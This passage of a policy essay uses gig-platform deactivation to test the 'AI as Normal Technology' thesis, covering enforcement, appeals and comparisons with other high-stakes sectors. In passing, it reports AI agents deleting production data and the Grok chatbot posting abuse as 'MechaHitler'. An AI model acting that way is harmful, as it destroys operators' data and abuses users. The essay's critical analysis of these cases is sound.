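Some platforms have changed in the direction that lawmakers wanted. Deliveroo stopped using its Italian booking system on 2 November 2020, almost eleven months after the unions sued and about two months before the ruling. It then told the Bologna court that the unions' demands no longer served a purpose. Legal pressure is a plausible cause, because a company that drops a disputed system before a ruling can argue that there is nothing left to decide, though Deliveroo may have had other reasons. An algorithm still assigned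 the orders after the change.

Glovo's change in Spain was larger and its cause is clearer. The company kept using self-employed riders for years after the Spanish law took effect, despite heavy fines. In December 2024 it announced that it would hire its riders, the day before its chief executive was due to testify in a criminal investigation into its employment practices. Delivery Hero, which owns Glovo, expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million. Employed riders in Spain are entitled to written reasons for a dismissal and can challenge it in a labor court, which is stronger protection than a reply from the platform's own support staff.

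The evidence on appeals is weaker. Uber promised drivers in Colorado reviews after the state passed its 2024 law, probably in response to it, but the promise alone doesn't show that drivers get them.

Costly restructuring is a sign that a law has force. A company that pays €100 million to comply must have expected defiance to cost even more. Spending €830 a month on someone who approves decisions in name only shows only that a company would rather not pay for real reviews. By this measure, laws on employment and pay have changed what platforms do much more than rules on human review have.

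A rule that only added a human reviewer would give platforms little reason to fight it or restructure their decisions, partly because review is cheap. In their October 2026 lawsuit over New York's law for delivery workers, Instacart reported deactivating about 5 percent of its workers in a year and Amazon about 2.9 percent. Lebowitz calculates that this is roughly 600 and 2,100 people. At €7.50 for a 15-minute check, reviewing all 2,700 cases would cost about €20,000 a year, surely less than the lawsuit. The companies object to other parts of the law, such as having to give workers details that Uber says would help them evade its fraud detection, and they complain that the law overrides their business judgment about who may use their apps.

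A strong rule does not always slow automation, however. New York's pay rule was strong enough to change how two large companies ran their apps every day, and as a result software locked more drivers out of work. A company's costly response to a rule therefore supports the normal-technology view only if it leaves people with more control over the software. Glovo's hiring of its riders probably meets that condition, but the lockouts clearly do not.

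## Whether platform work resembles other high-stakes uses of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay also discusses Uber's former self-driving car unit, describing its safety culture as notoriously lax. In March 2018, one of the unit's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber took its test fleet off the road the next day, the governor barred it from testing in the state about a week later, and the company eventually had to sell the unit. In 2018, Uber's software was also suspending drivers in Europe with no human involved, and this continued until 2022.

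Uber ran two automated systems that could do serious harm, and only one was stopped quickly. Because the same company ran both, its character can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that a death shocks people more than a closed account does. But different institutions were also responsible for the two systems, so how much we can infer from platforms about hospitals, airlines or banks depends on how closely the institutions responsible for each resemble those responsible for platforms.

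### Permits, costs and visible errors

Under prior approval, nobody may use a system until a regulator has licensed or cleared it. American makers of higher-risk medical devices need this approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. None of the laws on deactivation requires a regulator to clear fraud software before a platform uses it. Even the EU's Platform Work Directive, the strictest of them, only requires the platform's own staff to make each deactivation decision.

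A regulator can also take a permit away. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Like Nadia, Cruise was suspended first and argued its case afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe the license as revoked, think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. A data protection authority can order a company to stop using data, as the Italian one did with Foodinho's face checks, but it has to establish a violation first, and the software usually keeps running in the meantime.

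Regulators can act faster if they already supervise the industry. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a case where automation went wrong and new rules followed. About five weeks after the crash, regulators who already oversaw the exchanges approved the first new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. The Dutch data protection authority, which is responsible for almost every kind of business, took more than five years to deal with Uber.

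Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the control over AI, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." That depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose Nadia's platform takes a 25 percent commission, so she earns €900 a week from €1,200 in fares. The suspension that costs her a little over €1,000 costs the platform about €340 in lost commission if her passengers stay at home, and nothing if other drivers pick them up. The platform can also lose its own money to fraud that the software misses. A company in this position has good reason to set its software to suspend too many people.

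Doctors had to deal with the false alerts from Epic's sepsis tool, but they could complain, and the hospital was paying for their time. When an alert about Nadia is false, she bears the consequences herself. In his Seoul keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan mentioned companies that had rushed to automate business processes with AI agents and were now discovering the costs and legal liabilities, for instance when an agent deletes production data. Those companies suffer from their own mistakes, so they have a reason to slow down.

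Airlines need passengers to trust them, and doctors have professional bodies that can put pressure on a bad supplier. Drivers are not the platform's customers, and the platform can replace any one of them as long as others are waiting to drive. Ohm accused Narayanan and Kapoor of neglecting this imbalance of power. Drivers gain some power when they organize, as those behind the French complaint did.

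High-stakes uses of AI also differ in who can see the errors. After a car crash, people can usually work out which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The cause of a harm is much harder to establish with social media feeds. Deactivation has features of both, because each driver knows what happened and on which day, but only the platform can see how many other drivers it happened to.

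| Use of AI | Permission before launch | Main regulator | Who bears the cost of an error | Power of those harmed | Visibility of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Usually, for higher-risk devices | Specialized | Patients; also hospitals and makers, through liability | Patients weak alone, doctors strong | Often low until someone studies outcomes |
| Aviation | Yes | Specialized | Passengers and the airline | High | Very high |
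| Self-driving cars | In some places, such as California | Several, state and federal | Road users; also the company if it loses its permit | Moderate, with public support | High |
| Social media feeds | No | None for most of their history | Users and society | Low and scattered | Harm visible, cause disputed |
| Deactivation | No | Data protection and labor authorities | Mostly the worker | Low unless organized | Clear to the worker, hidden in total |

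Platform work most resembles social media. In both, companies could launch without approval, the harm fell mainly on other people, and regulators acted late. The slow response is harder to excuse in platform work because each harm is easier to trace.

### How much of the slowness elsewhere is due to law

Other high-stakes sectors do move slowly, but law is only one of the reasons. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with a "small but helpful role." In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra sums up his explanation that developers have to wait for their systems to encounter failures in the real world, and that people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. Neither limit did much to slow deactivation, because platforms already had records of past trips and drivers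 could only avoid being test subjects by leaving.

In the September 2025 guide to their essay published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control as an example of an institution that struggles to change. It still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, at enormous cost. Some of the slow diffusion in this high-stakes field therefore comes from an institution that finds any new system hard to adopt, rather than from safety standards that keep out unreliable AI.

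Medicine seems to support the normal-technology view better. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them, according to Narayanan's keynote in AI as Normal Technology. He explains this mainly by economics, since faster readings increase the demand for readings. AI has therefore spread in radiology as an aid to people who keep their jobs, much as he and Kapoor would expect, but device approval is at most part of the cause.

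Social media has not become noticeably more careful. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, describes how X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

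### Safety-critical or merely consequential

Deactivating a gig worker's account should count as a high-stakes use of AI under the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Later in the essay, they call automated decision-making in fields such as insurance, benefits and hiring highly consequential, and if hiring is included, dismissal should be as well. A defender of the claim might object that the relevant heading refers to "safety-critical areas" and that deactivation doesn't endanger lives. But the evidence under that heading comes from predictions about crime, insurance and child maltreatment, where the harm comes from decisions rather than accidents, and the forecast of slow diffusion that follows is about "high-consequence tasks".

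The defender could still narrow the claim to physical safety. That would exclude platforms, but it would also exclude the 50 applications, which are the essay's main evidence of a lag.

A more careful defense is that those 50 applications predict what people will do, while fraud software guesses what somebody has already done, so Nadia's suspension might not have made the list. But Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for caution, such as the difficulty of foreseeing how a model will fail, apply equally to guesses about the past.

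Their warning that risk varies within a field as well as between fields is more convincing. A two-hour block while someone checks a license is a nuisance, but a permanent closure can lead to a driver losing the car. Uber says that humans reviewed permanent closures for fraud, as the essay would lead us to expect, though the Dutch authority found no such review for low ratings.

### Simple software

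The software in these cases seems to have been fairly simple. Uber's fraud system applied dozens of rules, and a ratings cut-off needs only an average. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that institutions use decades-old methods for consequential decisions. But Uber Eats used facial recognition, a more complex technique, to decide whether Mr Manjang could work.

A defender also cannot exclude the simple systems on the grounds that they are not AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide in AI as Normal Technology that their views cover everything people call AI, and similar technologies that people call something else.

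Uber's fraud rules were simple, but that was little help to anyone outside the company, because drivers had never seen them and no outsider has published a test of how often they were wrong. Without outside checks, a simple rule can be as dangerous to a driver as a complicated one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to perform well in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They make this argument about the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI but present it as a general feature of how organizations adopt technology. No law required platforms to test their software this way, and there is no public evidence that Uber tried its fraud rules on less critical work first.

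### Institutions that catch up

Perhaps institutions need time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Lawmakers have dealt with platforms quickly by that standard. Since 2021, Seattle, Australia and the EU have passed rules on deactivation, and the ILO has adopted its convention.

This defense is reasonable outside Europe, where the platforms often came before the rules, though rules adopted after a practice has begun have not delayed it. In Europe, the restriction on automated decisions was decades older than Uber. Governments have also not all moved in the same direction. Britain has loosened its rule, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

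Critics of the normal-technology view would overstate their case if they called automated dismissal widespread in the years before any sanction, because nobody has published the number of workers affected. But Uber was dismissing workers automatically about three years before the first Italian fine, which is still a problem for the view's two proponents, who had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks.

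AI as Normal Technology usually answers claims of rapid adoption by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may take years to change their habits. According to its guide, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using the "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after they were introduced.

This answer works when the people affected have to learn the tool themselves, but drivers don't adopt fraud software. Once a platform has integrated the software into its operations and switched it on, the software can act on every driver the same day, whatever their habits. The same is true of job applicants, tenants and benefit claimants when an institution runs their cases through software. For these uses, gig work is a better guide to speed than chatbot adoption is.

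### Aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, and argues that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions. The group expects AI labs, governments and armed forces to matter most, and notes that the labs "are not heavily regulated".

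Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the criticism "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point, but they did address the claim about doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys presumably asked different questions. Either figure is poor evidence that high-stakes decisions are becoming automatic, because doctors were getting advice and still making the decision.

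Deactivation would have been a better example for the AI Futures Project, because the software made the decision itself even though the law prohibited this. Deactivation also lacks the guardrails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in medicine, since an employee who approves a suspension does not risk losing a professional license or being sued for malpractice.

Aggressive companies do not always lead their industries. In self-driving cars, Cruise and Uber were aggressive and had to give up, while cautious Waymo leads. Uber's deactivation software, by contrast, ran for years with little harm to the company. The most likely reason for the difference is that companies take more risks when others bear the harm from accidents, which is also how Narayanan and Kapoor explain races to the bottom.

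In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for settings that need high assurance, because rare errors are hard to eliminate. Platform work makes this forecast less reassuring, because a company can use unsuitable software for years if the errors mostly harm other people.

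A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that diffusion may be slow but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how powerful AI will become. It applies equally to fast adoption, so Uber's crude rules are no evidence that AI is powerful. But the platform record is still relevant to whether law slows automation, because that is a question about institutions.

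Much depends, then, on the institutions that govern later uses of AI. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which is separate from its law on gig work, required risk management programs and impact assessments. PYMNTS describes a proposal to replace these with disclosure, notice and rights to human review. On 12 May 2026 the legislature passed a narrower law that covers decisions in lending, employment, health care and insurance, according to *Daily Briefing* (2026). People affected by those decisions would get protections much like those of deactivated drivers.

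Even a strong existing regulator may leave new AI systems out of its rules. According to the newsletter essay *Out of Scope*, American banking agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from their guidance on model risk, while India's central bank proposed in June 2026 to include AI models in its own. Other banking law still applies to American lenders.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens, who study the governance of new technologies, that controls imposed before deployment suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to know in advance. They still approve of sector rules such as the FDA's, and their best examples of law slowing AI come from sectors where a regulator can refuse or withdraw permission. If employers, lenders and insurers need only give notice and offer a review, gig work is a closer precedent for them than medical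 devices or aircraft.
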